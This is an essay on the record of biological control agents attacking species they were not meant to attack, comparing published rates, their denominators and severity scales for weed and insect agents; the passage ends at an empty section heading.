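# How often released agents exceed their intended reach: the biological control record and its lessons for testing AI

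## What is biological control, and what counts as exceeding the intended reach?

Biological control is the use of one living organism to reduce the numbers of another. The released organism is the agent, and the pest or weed it is meant to suppress is the target. Some agents are predators, such as ladybirds. Others are parasitoids, insects (mostly wasps and flies) whose young grow in or on a single host and kill it. Agents released against weeds are mostly plant-eating insects and mites, and occasionally fungi that cause plant disease.

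A common explanation for why foreign species become pests is that they often leave behind the predators, parasites and diseases that kept them scarce at home, so their numbers grow. *Sustainable use and conservation of microbial and invertebrate biological control agents* (Buitenhuis, Cock and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to find enemies that evolved with the pest in its native range and release them where it is causing trouble. Many such releases have failed, and a few have been highly successful. In a minority of cases, the agent has also attacked species that nobody wanted harmed, or spread to countries that had never released it. The size of that minority depends heavily on what is counted as exceeding the intended reach.

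### The vedalia beetle

The case that made biological control well known began around 1868, when cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, appeared on acacias in Menlo Park, California. By 1886 it was ruining southern California's young citrus industry. Growers tried washes, cyanide fumigation and, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bug That Saved California*, gunpowder blasts, but many gave up and burned their trees.

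UC Riverside's *Cottony-Cushion Scale* describes the search for the scale's natural enemies. Charles Riley, chief entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, believed that they kept its numbers down in Australia, and in August 1888 his assistant Albert Koebele sailed there to collect them. Congress would not pay for foreign travel, so Koebele went on State Department money, as a delegate to an exposition in Melbourne. He was looking for a parasitic fly, but on 15 October, in a garden in North Adelaide, he also saw a small ladybird eating a large female scale. This was the vedalia beetle, *Novius cardinalis* (*Rodolia cardinalis* in older works). When Riley heard about the beetle, he still thought the fly was more promising.

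The first beetles reached Los Angeles at the end of November. Riley's field agent there, Daniel Coquillett, put them under a tent around an infested orange tree, where they attacked the scale at once. By late March 1889 he had received 514 beetles. In early April, when the scale on that tree was nearly gone, he opened one side of the tent. By 12 June, 10,555 beetles had gone out to 208 growers. J. R. Dobbins, whose grove had received some of the original stock, reported in July that all of his 3,200 trees were swarming with beetles. By the end of that month he had none left to give away, because his orchard had run out of scale. The project had cost less than $5,000, and Riley wrote that by the end of the year the pest no longer mattered to Californian citrus growing.

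The trial in the tent had shown that the beetle ate the scale. In UC Riverside's account, nobody asks what else it might eat. The beetle's diet was narrow, and when scale ran short that autumn the beetles ate each other, so the omission seems to have done no harm in this case.

### Why a release is hard to take back

Koebele's project is the model for classical biological control, in which people release a foreign natural enemy so that it establishes permanently and keeps suppressing the target without further help. In augmentative control, growers release large numbers of an agent, usually bought from a commercial producer, into a particular crop. They do not expect it to last from one cropping cycle to the next, so they repeat the release when the pest returns. *Biological control using invertebrates and microorganisms* (van Lenteren, Bolckmans and colleagues, 2018) puts the area under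 augmentative control at more than 30 million hectares.

The distinction rests on what people expect an agent to do, and agents do not always do it. Growers in Europe and North America used the Asian ladybird *Harmonia axyridis* for augmentative control, and other programmes released it to establish. It now lives wild on both continents, where it taints wine when it gets in among the grapes. *Exotic biological control agents* (Hajek, Hurley and colleagues) links it to falling numbers of native ladybirds.

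*Do new Access and Benefit Sharing procedures … threaten the future of biological control?* (Cock, van Lenteren and colleagues, 2009) lists 7,094 introductions for classical control up to 2006, involving about 2,677 species of invertebrate agent. The list leaves out vertebrates such as the cane toad. Roughly 80 per cent of the introductions were against insect pests and 18 per cent against weeds. The paper also cites an older database of insects released against other insects, in which 30 per cent of 4,769 introductions are known to have established and 11 per cent gave substantial control of the target.

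Classical agents that take hold are very difficult to remove because they breed and spread without anyone's help, which is also what makes them useful. A farmer who regrets a pesticide can stop spraying it. But Coquillett soon found vedalia beetles an eighth of a mile from the trees where he had put them, having spread "of their own accord", and nobody could have gathered up the 63,000 that Dobbins alone handed out in about two months. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's training module *Managing Invasive Plants* calls classical control of weeds irreversible, without qualification. That is slightly too strong at the local level, since cold winters often kill off the vedalia beetle and insecticides can wipe it out in places. But growers suffer these losses where they want the beetle, and neither cold nor insecticides offer a way to remove an unwanted agent from a whole region, so almost everything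 depends on the decision to release.

### Other species, other places, other routes

An agent's intended reach is its target, in the places where the people releasing it meant it to act. An agent can exceed this reach in three ways.

The agent may feed on, parasitize or infect species other than its target. Biologists call this non-target attack when it happens in the field after release.

An agent may also spread beyond the places where it was released. In 1957 the cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, was attacking native prickly pears on Caribbean islands, where governments had released it to control them. It later reached Florida, either on its own or in nursery plants, and now threatens prickly pears there, including one critically endangered species. The moth was still eating the same kind of plant, but in a country that had not chosen to introduce it.

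Finally, an agent may harm a species it never attacks, through its effects on the food web. The simplest such effect is competition, where the agent eats the prey that a native predator needs. A less obvious one involves a shared enemy. Hajek and colleagues describe a field experiment on the Finnish island of Åland, in which the ecologists van Nouhuys and Hanski placed 250 to 300 cocoons of one parasitic wasp near the larval nests of a butterfly that is host to another wasp. The two wasps have no host in common, so they could not compete. But the extra cocoons fed a third wasp that parasitises both. Its numbers rose, and the butterfly's own wasp declined steeply and vanished from some sites. The experiment was not a biological control project, but an agent that breeds in large numbers could have the same effect even if it attacked only its target. Effects through the food web can also be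 beneficial, and van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, include benefits to non-target species in their list of impacts.

Early practitioners often regarded a broad diet as an advantage, because an agent with other things to eat could survive while the pest was scarce. If such an agent ate native insects in 1920, it was arguably doing what its importers had intended. *How SafIs Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), a worldwide review of weed agents, counts any attack in the field on native or useful plants, whether or not anyone foresaw it. It excludes feeding seen only in experiments and attack confined to invasive relatives of the target. Ignoring expectations seems the right choice, since it is hard to find out what early importers privately expected, but the resulting counts mix surprises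 with outcomes that somebody predicted and accepted.

### What an agent can eat, and what it does eat

Whether an agent attacks other species depends on its host range, a term with two easily confused meanings. *Is host-specificity of weed biological control agents likely to evolve rapidly following establishment?* (van Klinken and Edwards, 2002) defines the fundamental host range as all the species that an agent of a given genetic make-up can use. The realised host range is the species it actually uses in a particular environment. The realised range is often smaller because an agent in the field may never meet some of its possible hosts, or may meet them only alongside a species it prefers. Experimenters find the fundamental range by confining inexperienced insects with a single test species, in good conditions, for their whole lives.

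An insect can sometimes develop on many more plants in the laboratory than it attacks after release. In laboratory tests, the leaf beetle *Leptinotarsa texana* developed on aubergine and on several nightshades native to South Africa. Biologists still released it in South Africa against an invasive nightshade, partly because nobody had recorded it as a pest of aubergine in its native range. It is now abundant there, and Hinz and colleagues know of only one attack on aubergine, in a private patch.

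The realised range can also widen with no change in the agent. The leaf beetle *Chrysolina quadrigemina* was released in California in 1946 to control St John's wort, and was first found on a related ornamental plant in 1975. Some biologists interpreted this as rapid evolution. Van Klinken and Edwards point out that the ornamental had always been within the beetle's fundamental range, and that roadside planting of it had increased by the time anyone saw the damage, which may fully explain the case. In the literature up to 2002, they found no weed agent attacking a plant outside its defined fundamental range. An agent's habits in its native country are therefore useful evidence about what it will do elsewhere, although it will encounter different plants there.

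### How long the attack lasts

Hinz and colleagues sort non-target attack by whether it can persist. Collateral damage is the temporary kind, and it occurs when an agent multiplies, exhausts its target, and feeds on nearby unrelated plants, typically within 50 metres. The agent cannot develop on these plants, so the feeding stops within days or a couple of weeks. In Oregon, *Galerucella* leaf beetles became so numerous in residential areas that they briefly ate roses.

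Spillover affects relatives of the target. The agent can often grow to maturity on these plants but cannot sustain a population on them, so the attack fades if the target disappears. In 1997 Canada released the weevil *Mogulones crucifer* to control houndstongue, a pasture weed, and the weevil also attacked a native wildflower, *Hackelia micrantha*. Researchers followed sites with and without houndstongue for three years and found that the attack on the wildflower did not persist where there was no houndstongue. In their population models, the weevil pushed houndstongue below replacement level but not the wildflower.

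In sustained attack, the agent can maintain a population on the non-target species without the target. The European thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* does this on native thistles in North America. Sustained attack is the most likely of the three kinds to cause a population-level effect, meaning a decline in the species rather than just damage to individual plants.

Sorting the cases involves some judgement. Where information was thin, Hinz and colleagues treated an attack as sustained if the agent had colonised isolated stands of the non-target plant or had shown a fairly broad diet in tests before release. An agent can also belong in more than one category. Australia released the sap-sucking bug *Aconophora compressa* once, in 1995, and it caused collateral damage, spillover and sustained attack on different plants, which Hinz and colleagues record as three cases.

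### Base rates and their denominators

A base rate is the share of past cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that had a given outcome. It gives anyone deciding on a new release a starting estimate before the details of that release are known. If one in ten comparable agents attacked non-target species, one in ten is a reasonable first guess at the chance that the next agent will too. It is hard to decide which agents are comparable and what to divide by.

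Suppose that ten countries release the same agent and it causes harm in one of them. The rate of harm is 1 in 1 per agent and 1 in 10 per release. Both rates are correct, but the first estimates how likely a species is to cause harm somewhere eventually if people keep using it, while the second estimates how often a single introduction causes harm. An advocate of biological control will be tempted to quote the lower rate and a critic the higher one, and readers who don't know the denominators can't tell that both rates describe the same record.

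The choice between counting by agent and counting by release matters because people reuse agents unevenly. About 1,607 of the species in Cock and colleagues' compilation were used only once. The other 1,070 account for nearly 5,500 introductions, about five each, and the vedalia beetle alone went to 56 countries. When countries copy a release that went well elsewhere, each uneventful repeat lowers the per-release rate without changing the per-agent rate. In the weed record, non-target attack involves 13.1 per cent of agents but 8.0 per cent of releases. The per-release rate could also be the higher of the two. If only ten of a hundred agents attacked non-target species, but did so at every release, and those ten were released five times each while the others were released once, the rate would be 10 per cent per agent and 36 per cent per release.

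Hinz and colleagues use "release" in a technical sense, counting a new one when the country, the source of the agents or the target weed changes. By that rule, distributing beetles to 208 Californian growers does not add to the count. Koebele's work would still count as more than one release, because he took beetles from Adelaide and, on his way home, from Napier in New Zealand.

The rate of harm also depends on whether the total includes releases that failed to establish. If thirty of a hundred releases establish and three do harm, the rate is 3 per cent of releases but 10 per cent of establishments. The second figure is more relevant to a regulator who expects an agent to establish.

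The choice of reference class also matters. A specialist beetle released against a weed has little in common with a predatory snail, and pooling them would misrepresent both. A narrower class, such as insects released against weeds since 1990, resembles the next candidate for release more closely. But it contains fewer cases, and there has been less time to observe the effects of the most recent ones.

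## How often have released agents attacked species they were not meant to attack?

About one in eight agents released against weeds has gone on to attack native or useful plants. There is less data on agents released against insects. The published rates depend so heavily on what the reviewers counted that later authors have misquoted the best-known one.

### Agents released against weeds

The weed figure comes from Hinz and colleagues. They started with the 2014 edition of a world catalogue of weed agents, which they had helped compile and which lists deliberate releases with their dates, countries and outcomes. They added records of non-target attack from ten earlier reviews, from theses and unpublished reports, and from individual researchers to those already in the catalogue. A search of a large database of agricultural abstracts found no further records. They included releases only up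 to 2008, the year of the latest release known to have led to an attack, because later agents had probably had too little time to attack non-target species or be observed doing so.

Between 1863 and 2008, people released 457 species of agent against weeds, in 1,517 releases. Sixty of the species (13.1 per cent) attacked native or useful plants in the field, and 122 of the releases (8.0 per cent) led to such an attack. Forty-two of the 457 species (9.2 per cent) attacked native plants.

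The rate per release is lower than the rate per agent because the same agent is often released in several countries. Agents were released an average of 3.3 times each, but those that attacked non-target species have recorded attacks from an average of only two releases. Whether an agent attacks other species depends largely on what grows in the receiving country, since a weevil that can live on native thistles will do no harm to them in a country that has none.

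Several of the decisions Hinz and colleagues made about what to count push the rates up. When a country had released one agent against four weeds and it later attacked another plant, usually nobody could tell which release was responsible, so they counted all four. Where two closely related beetles had been released together, as happened with two pairs, they counted both. They also included three agents whose responsibility is unproven. In Oregon, for example, hoverfly larvae were found in a native thistle but could not be reared to adults for identification. No hoverfly native to Oregon is known to live in thistles, so the larvae probably belonged to a species released against weedy ones. These decisions make little difference to the rate per agent. Removing all three doubtful agents and one beetle from each pair would still leave 55 of 457, or 12 per cent. Any undocumented attacks would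 make the recorded rate too low.

The 457 agents include some that never established, which makes more difference to the rate. Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018), in *Biological control of weeds*, used the same catalogue, with releases up to 2012, and found that 332 of 468 agent species (70.9 per cent) had established somewhere. If the same share of the 457 established, and nearly all the attacks came from those that did, about 18 per cent of established agents have attacked native or useful plants, and about 13 per cent native plants.

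### What the weed agents attacked

Some releases led to more than one kind of attack, and counting each kind separately gives 132 cases. Nineteen of these (14.4 per cent) were collateral damage, 58 (43.9 per cent) were spillover and 43 (32.6 per cent) were sustained attack, the kind most likely to reduce a population. Ten more could have been either spillover or sustained attack, and two had too little information to classify. Eighteen agents, about 4 per cent of those released, caused all 43 cases of sustained attack.

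The attacked plants were mostly relatives of the target, belonging to the same family in 76 per cent of cases and to the same genus in 45 per cent. Of the 32 cases outside the family, 19 were collateral damage, in which the agent fed only briefly. The other 13 involved five agents with broad diets, released between 1902 and 1960 against lantana, a shrub that invades pastures, after little or no testing. No other weed agent in the record has done more than feed briefly on plants outside its target's family. This is the most useful regularity in the weed data, and it is tidier than I would expect from a century and a half of releases in dozens of countries.

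Half of the cases of non-target attack involved only one or two plant species, and 19 per cent involved more than six. Some agents attacked several categories of plant, such as natives and crops. Counting each category separately gives 178 instances, 83 of them involving native plants. Crops, ornamentals and other introduced plants each make up between 13 and 16 per cent of the instances, and timber trees and other plants of economic value make up most of the rest.

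The type of agent seems to matter less than its relationship to the target. Among beetles, moths and flies, which make up most of the agents, between 11 and 15 per cent of species attacked non-target plants. One of the 29 fungi and none of the ten mites did, but these groups are too small to show that fungi and mites are safer.

Pemberton (2000), in *Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control*, had already found the same pattern in a smaller group, the 117 weed agents introduced up to 1994 that established in the continental United States, Hawaii and the Caribbean. Fifteen of them (12.8 per cent) used native plants, 41 species in all. Thirty-six of those species were in the same genus as a target weed, and four more were in closely allied genera. A lace bug released against lantana also attacked the remaining species, the Hawaiian plant *Myoporum sandwicense*. Pemberton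 concluded that the best way to protect native plants is to choose target weeds with few or no native relatives, and agents with narrow diets. Hinz and colleagues agree in general, but they point out that many damaging weeds have numerous native relatives, and that biological control may be the only remedy left for some of them.

They also repeated Pemberton's count for the same regions with releases up to 2008. They found that 20 of 211 agents (9.5 per cent) had attacked native plants, and suggest that the fall from 12.8 per cent may reflect better testing. But Pemberton counted only the 117 agents that had established, whereas the 211 are all the agents released, whether or not they established. If about seven in ten of the 211 established, as in the worldwide record, the rate among established agents is about 13 per cent and has not fallen. This comparison is therefore not evidence of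 an improvement.

### Differences between regions

Australia has released more than twice as many weed agents as either Hawaii or South Africa, yet about as many of its agents have attacked non-target plants. The share of agents that do so is above average in North America. One possible reason for Australia's lower share is that its native plants are less closely related to its weeds. Among releases that led to an attack, 87 per cent in North America involved native plants, compared with 48 per cent in Australia. The attacked plants belonged to the same family as the target weed in 89 per cent of North American cases and 53 per cent of Australian ones.

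This explanation is plausible for North America, which has many native plants in the same genera as its weeds. It is less convincing for Australia, because New Zealand and Hawaii also have very distinctive floras and their rates are not unusually low. Hinz and colleagues therefore leave the Australian figure partly unexplained. They also find that the difference between Australia and North America is no longer statistically significant when they count by release.

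Rates of non-target attack per release are low in Oceania and in Africa outside South Africa. Hinz and colleagues offer two explanations. These regions may have had less money and fewer trained people to look for attacks, so the low rates may partly reflect attacks that were missed. Or they may have copied projects that had already gone well elsewhere, in which case the low rates are real and reusing a proven agent is a good way to avoid non-target attacks. Their data cannot distinguish between the two. Monitoring is probably most thorough in New Zealand, where 8 of 50 agents (16 per cent) have attacked non-target plants. The rate is 24 per cent among agents that were systematically surveyed.

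South America and Eurasia have no recorded attacks, but they had released only 14 and 11 agents, respectively. At the worldwide rate, one would expect only one or two agents in each place to attack unintended species, so the lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that the rate is lower there.

### Did common agents attack more often?

Highly abundant agents attacked non-target plants only slightly more often than less abundant ones. The catalogue grades abundance roughly, with "high" meaning that several individuals live on most or all of the target plants examined. Of 336 releases with high abundance, 46 (13.7 per cent) led to non-target attack, compared with 39 of 316 (12.3 per cent) with moderate or low abundance. Hinz and colleagues print the second rate as 13.4 per cent, but this is evidently a misprint, because their chi-square of 0.261 fits the counts and not the printed percentage.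 The misprint does not affect their conclusion, since a gap of 1.4 percentage points in samples of this size could easily be chance. Both rates are well above the overall 8.0 per cent, which also includes releases that failed to establish.

From this they infer that tests before release can reliably predict an agent's host range even if the agent later becomes very common. The data seem to me too weak to support that. The samples are small enough that the true difference could be about six points. Counting only whether any attack occurred also leaves out how much damage the agent did, which abundance would probably affect most. By their own definitions, collateral damage and spillover, which together make up 58 per cent of the cases, happen when agents are numerous. The most likely explanation for this discrepancy is that the abundance grades describe whole regions, so an agent graded as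 scarce can still become numerous locally.

### Agents released against insects

None of the main reviews of agents released against insects gives an equivalent worldwide count. They cover single regions and differ in what they include. In *The colonization of native phytophagous insects in North America by exotic parasitoids*, Hawkins and Marino (1997) searched the host records of 313 parasitoid species introduced to North America and found that 16 per cent had at least one native host. The study covers only parasitoids introduced against insects that go through a pupal stage, such as moths, beetles and flies, so it leaves out parasitoids of aphids and scale insects, as well as all predators.

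Hawkins and Marino also tested whether six biological and ecological characteristics could predict which parasitoids would take up native hosts. The characteristics were largely useless, and they concluded that there are "no rules of thumb" for such predictions. The finding for weeds was much more encouraging. Of the 43 cases of sustained attack, 33 were on plants in the target's own family, and the other ten came from broad feeders released in the early years. However, Hawkins and Marino's finding concerns general traits and existing records, and they partly blamed the quality of the data. It does not rule out learning something by offering a particular wasp a particular caterpillar in a test.

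Hawaii has a longer and more varied record. *A Review of Biological Control Introductions in Hawaii* (Funasaki, Lai and colleagues, 1988) lists 679 species released there between 1890 and 1985, of which 243 established. Of the established species, 157 were recorded attacking only their targets, and another 53 (21.8 per cent) attacked only their targets and other pests. The remaining 33 (13.6 per cent) attacked native or beneficial species. Twenty attacked native species and 17 attacked beneficial ones, including four that attacked both.

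Later reviewers have misreported these figures. Hajek and colleagues, and Messing and Wright (2006) in *Biological control of invasive species*, give 22 per cent as the share of Hawaiian agents reported from non-target hosts. But that figure counts only the 53 species whose only non-target hosts were other pests, which few people would complain about. In total, 86 of the 243 agents, or 35 per cent, attacked something besides the target, and 14 per cent attacked something people wanted to keep.

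Even the correct figures depend on how precisely the importers named their target. Early programmes often released an agent against "aphids" or "mealybugs" in general, and Funasaki and colleagues counted such an agent as specific if it attacked only that group. But an agent released against the green scale and later found on the black scale counted as non-specific. An agent that attacks many species could therefore count as specific if its target was stated vaguely. The ladybird *Hyperaspis fimbriolata* was still not counted as specific, even though Hawaii imported it against mealybugs, because biologists have recorded it there only on a native mealybug.

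Among the 243 established species, the rate of such attacks also varied widely by type of agent. Of the 177 predatory and parasitic insects and mites, 22 (12.4 per cent) attacked native or beneficial species, and 15 (8.5 per cent) attacked native ones. Five of the ten snails and vertebrates attacked native or beneficial species, including the barn owl, which was brought in to eat rats and mice and has also eaten six species of native bird. The ten dung beetles, released to destroy the dung in which livestock flies breed, eat only dung. The list leaves out the mongoose and the myna bird because private citizens brought them in before the Hawaiian government set up procedures for biological control in 1890.

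Some released agents attacked other released agents. Nine of Hawaii's parasitic insects attacked 13 species that people had introduced on purpose, 11 of them for weed control. Messing and Wright describe one of the nine, the wasp *Eupelmus cushmani*, which came from Guatemala in 1934 to control the pepper weevil. It turned out to attack moth larvae, fruit flies and other parasitic wasps, and it kills a fly that Hawaii uses against a weed.

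### The native moths of Kauai

Funasaki and colleagues were partly answering critics who blamed biological control for the disappearance of native Hawaiian moths. In the published records they found only six introduced parasitic insects that attacked native moths or butterflies, and most of these cases were based on one or a few observations. They suspected that parasites and predators that reached Hawaii by accident were doing more of the harm.

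A later field survey on the island of Kauai, published by Henneman and Memmott in 2001, is less reassuring. According to Hajek and colleagues, it found that species introduced for biological control were the main parasitoids attacking native moths there. None of those introduced species was released after 1945.

The two findings are compatible, because a few agents can be responsible for most of the attacks. Funasaki and colleagues' own tables are consistent with this. They list 27 native insects as hosts of introduced parasitic insects, and a single fly, *Lespesia archippivora*, accounts for 11 of them. Hawaii released the fly against armyworms in the 1890s. The Kauai survey measured how much of the parasitism of native moths came from agents, which cannot be converted into the share of agents that attack native moths. But it does show why a low share should only slightly reassure anyone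 concerned about the moths.

### What Florida's agents could attack

Frank and McCoy (2007), in *The risk of classical biological control in Florida*, listed 60 agents (59 insects and a nematode) that Florida had imported and established from 1899 to 2003. They gathered worldwide records of each agent's hosts or prey, along with laboratory results for the weed agents, to assess whether it might attack any species native to Florida. They found that 24 of the 60 (40 per cent) might have at least one native species within their host or prey range.

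This measures opportunity, so it will usually exceed the share of agents that have attacked a native species. Frank and McCoy judged that fewer than ten agents had probably changed the numbers of any non-target species, and they found no documented case of a substantial effect. A single entry can rest on very little evidence. For example, Florida released the parasitic wasp *Ageniaspis citricola* in 1994 against the citrus leafminer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel through citrus leaves. Tests in Australia had suggested that the wasp used no other host, but observers in Florida once saw it attack a related native moth, which is a pest of mahogany.

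Frank and McCoy left out the cactus moth and the ladybird *Harmonia axyridis* because both arrived from elsewhere, and neither was an import that Florida released and established for biological control. A list of one state's own releases is therefore a poor measure of the total harm that agents do in that state.

### Which rates can be compared

The table gives the rates with their denominators. I calculated some of the Hawaiian ones from Funasaki and colleagues' counts.

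| Source | Agents and region | Period of release | Denominator | What counts as attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinz and colleagues | Weed agents, worldwide | 1863–2008 | 457 species released | Any field attack on native or useful plants | 13.1% (60) |
| Hinz and colleagues | Weed agents, worldwide | 1863–2008 | 1,517 releases | Same | 8.0% (122) |
| Hinz and colleagues | Weed agents, worldwide | 1863–2008 | 457 species released | Attack on native plants | 9.2% (42) |
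| Pemberton | Weed agents, continental US, Hawaii and Caribbean | To 1994 | 117 species established | Development on native plants | 12.8% (15) |
| Hinz and colleagues | Weed agents, same regions as Pemberton | To 2008 | 211 species released | Attack on native plants | 9.5% (20) |
| Hawkins and Marino | Parasitoids of insects with a pupal stage, North America | Before 1990 | 313 species introduced | At least one native insect host on record | 16% |
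| Funasaki and colleagues | All agents, Hawaii | 1890–1985 | 243 species established | Any species besides the target | 35.4% (86) |
| Funasaki and colleagues | All agents, Hawaii | 1890–1985 | 243 species established | Other pests only | 21.8% (53) |
| Funasaki and colleagues | All agents, Hawaii | 1890–1985 | 243 species established | Native or beneficial species | 13.6% (33) |
| Funasaki and colleagues | All agents, Hawaii | 1890–1985 | 243 species established | Native species | 8.2% (20) |
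| Funasaki and colleagues | Predatory and parasitic insects and mites, Hawaii | 1890–1985 | 177 species established | Native species | 8.5% (15) |
| Funasaki and colleagues | Parasitic insects only, Hawaii | 1890–1985 | 283 species released | Native species | 3.9% (11) |
| Frank and McCoy | All agents, Florida | 1899–2003 | 60 species established | Native species within the possible host range | 40% (24) |

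Some of the closest matches in the table are coincidences. The 13.1 per cent for weed agents worldwide is a share of agents released, while the 13.6 per cent for Hawaii is a share of agents established. As a share of agents established, the worldwide weed figure is about 18 per cent.

The record does not settle whether weed agents or predatory and parasitic agents attack native species more often. In the fairest comparison of established agents, weed agents have the higher rate, at 12.8 per cent (Pemberton) against 8.5 per cent for Hawaii's predatory and parasitic insects and mites. When all released agents are counted, the fairest comparison is between Hinz and colleagues' 9.5 per cent for weed agents and Hawkins and Marino's 16 per cent for parasitoids, both from roughly the same part of the world. The rates for predatory and parasitic agents are probably less complete, because damage to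 a plant is easier to notice than a wasp larva inside a native caterpillar, which somebody has to collect and rear.

The most troubling gap is between the two parasitoid figures. Both give the share of released species that attacked native hosts, yet it is 16 per cent in North America and 3.9 per cent in Hawaii. Part of the gap may come from the groups covered, since the Hawaiian figure includes parasitoids of scale insects and aphids. Part may come from geography, because a continent has many more native insects for an agent to encounter and more entomologists to notice attacks. Nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

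A regulator considering a new weed agent can therefore start from a chance of about 13 per cent that the agent, if it establishes, will attack some native plant, and then adjust that figure for how many native relatives the weed has. For parasitoids, the comparable figures range from about one in 25 to one in six of the species released, which is so wide that the regulator has to rely mostly on the details of the particular wasp.

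## How severe was the harm, and which agents caused it?

Biologists have good evidence that an agent reduced native populations, or seriously threatened them, for fewer than 1% of the agents released against weeds. The documented share is also below 1% for insects released against other insects, but that figure is much less certain. The agents that did the most damage include a weevil, a fly, a snail and a toad. A broad diet explains the harm in some of these cases, but not in the weevil's.

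### A scale from minimal to massive

Non-target attack includes both a beetle that chews a few leaves and a moth that is wiping out a cactus. To separate such cases by severity, Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, adapted a five-step scale that New Zealand's environmental regulator uses to assess new organisms and applied it to past releases of agents against weeds.

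| Step | Individual plants | Plant population | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Occasional feeding, with little successful development of the agent | No effect | A gorse moth on a related broom in New Zealand |
| Minor | Feeding damage | Seasonal feeding on fewer than half the plants, which recover | The St John's wort beetle on a native relative in California |
| Moderate | Reduced fitness | The agent sustains itself on the plant and affects its reproduction | A rosette-feeding weevil on tall thistle in North America |
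| Major | Some plants die and others reproduce less | A readily detectable effect | The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* on Platte thistle in Nebraska |
| Massive | Plants die before reproducing | Rapid decline or loss of the species | The cactus moth on a rare prickly pear in Florida |

The upper steps also cover damage to habitats and ecosystems. Suckling and Sforza call an impact significant only if it is moderate or worse, because the plant's population begins to suffer at that level. This is a sensible boundary for conservation, but it excludes damage that people may still mind, such as roses losing their leaves.

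Of the 512 agents released up to May 2012, 469 (91.6 per cent) had no recorded impact on plants other than their targets. Another 33 had minimal impacts and six had minor ones (together 7.6 per cent). The remaining four (0.8 per cent) had moderate or worse impacts. All of the significant impacts were on cacti and thistles in the same genus as the target. Attacks on plants in other families had at most minor impacts, and attacks on crops and ornamentals had at most minimal ones.

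The 91.6 per cent is probably too high. Hinz and colleagues compiled a fuller record, in which about 87 per cent of agents have no known attack. Suckling and Sforza relied mainly on published literature and set aside 53 of their 193 records because they had too little information to judge severity. The attacks they missed were probably mostly mild, since severe ones attract more attention.

Their abstract also gives 91.6 per cent as the share of impacts, rather than agents, that were minimal or minor. This looks like a slip, because it lists 11 more serious impacts out of 140, which would make the share 92.1 per cent.

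### Two weed agents or four?

Hinz and colleagues name only two agents, 0.4 per cent of their total, whose sustained attack could reduce a non-target population. These are *Rhinocyllus conicus* and another European thistle weevil, *Larinus planus*, which they call *Larinus carlinae*. Suckling and Sforza's four are these two, the cactus moth and the rosette-feeding weevil *Trichosirocalus horridus*.

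The two reviews largely agree about what happened. Hinz and colleagues accept that the cactus moth is a serious threat in Florida, but they treat it separately because nobody released it there. Suckling and Sforza write that it is too early to tell how much harm *Trichosirocalus* does and that "moderate" may be too high a rating. Hinz and colleagues consider its attacks on native thistles well documented, but do not include it among the agents that could reduce a population.

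The range of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent is a share of agents released. If about seven in ten established, the range is roughly 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of established agents. The risk is much higher among the 18 agents that caused sustained attack, since two of them, or one in nine, were the weevils.

Suckling and Sforza also say that only two of their four agents, *Rhinocyllus* and *Trichosirocalus*, were deliberately introduced to the places where they did harm. This is too generous to biological control when it comes to *Larinus*. According to *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003), entomologists considered introducing this weevil in the 1960s but decided against it because it had a broader diet than *Rhinocyllus*. It turned up in the northeastern United States anyway in 1971. Between 1990 and 2000, state and federal agencies then distributed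 it to six western states and British Columbia to control Canada thistle.

The weevil crossed the Atlantic by accident, but agencies deliberately released it on public land in Colorado. There it destroyed 75 per cent of the main seed-producing flower heads of Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native plant. Canada thistle growing nearby lost only about 5 per cent of its seed, and there was no sign that the weevil caused that loss.

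### Agents released against insects

People have released more than 2,000 foreign agents worldwide against insects and other arthropods. Hajek and colleagues report measured harm to native biodiversity from eight of them, about 0.4 per cent. Six are parasitoids and two are ladybirds, including *Harmonia axyridis*.

Most of the eight did their damage differently from the weed agents. The thistle weevils and the cactus moth ate relatives of their targets, but only two of the six parasitoids, both flies, harmed native species mainly by parasitising them. The other four are wasps that displaced native parasitoids, in most cases probably by competing with them for hosts. In Italy, for example, *Lysiphlebus testaceipes*, a wasp that attacks aphids, has reduced native parasitoids.

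Some of the eight cases are uncertain. One is *Bessa remota*, a fly that Fiji imported to control the coconut moth. Several writers have blamed the fly for the extinction of both the coconut moth and a native relative. Hajek and colleagues cite a more recent assessment that a thorough survey was needed before anyone drew that conclusion.

Louda and colleagues cite a worldwide review by Lynch and Thomas that counted introductions rather than species of agent. It found reports of non-target effects from 92 introductions (1.7 per cent) and evidence of significant harm to populations from 18 (about 0.3 per cent). But Lynch and Thomas thought such effects were heavily under-reported, and estimated that as many as 11 per cent of introductions might have had serious ones, more than 30 times the documented rate. There is no comparable doubt about the weed figures, so it would be unwise to conclude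 from the similar percentages that the two kinds of agent are equally safe.

Ten agents of all kinds qualify if we count only those that people deliberately introduced for classical control in the region where they did harm, and for which there is good evidence of an effect on native populations. Seven harmed native species directly: the Indian mongoose, mosquitofish, the cane toad, the rosy wolfsnail, *Rhinocyllus*, the fly *Compsilura concinnata* and the wasp *Cotesia glomerata*. The other three, all seed flies released against weeds, had indirect effects.

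This rule excludes some of the most notorious cases. It excludes the cactus moth in Florida because nobody released it there, and *Larinus* because it first reached North America by accident. It excludes *Harmonia* in Europe because growers used it there for augmentative control, and in the United States because it is unclear whether its effects on native ladybirds extend beyond farmland. *Cotesia glomerata* is a doubtful inclusion because it may have reached North America inside its hosts before anyone released it.

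*Compsilura* is the only insect released against other insects that appears both among these ten and among Hajek and colleagues' eight. Two careful attempts to identify the worst agents can therefore produce almost entirely different lists. Both totals are small, but they clearly depend on the standard of evidence and on how the agent arrived.

Successes far outnumber documented cases of harm. Classical control has at least partly suppressed 226 insect pests and heavily damaged 57 weeds, or about 28 target species for each of the ten harmful agents. The comparison is rough because a pest counts as a success even if an agent suppressed it in only one country, and because harm is harder to notice than the disappearance of a pest farmers complained about.

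### The thistle weevil

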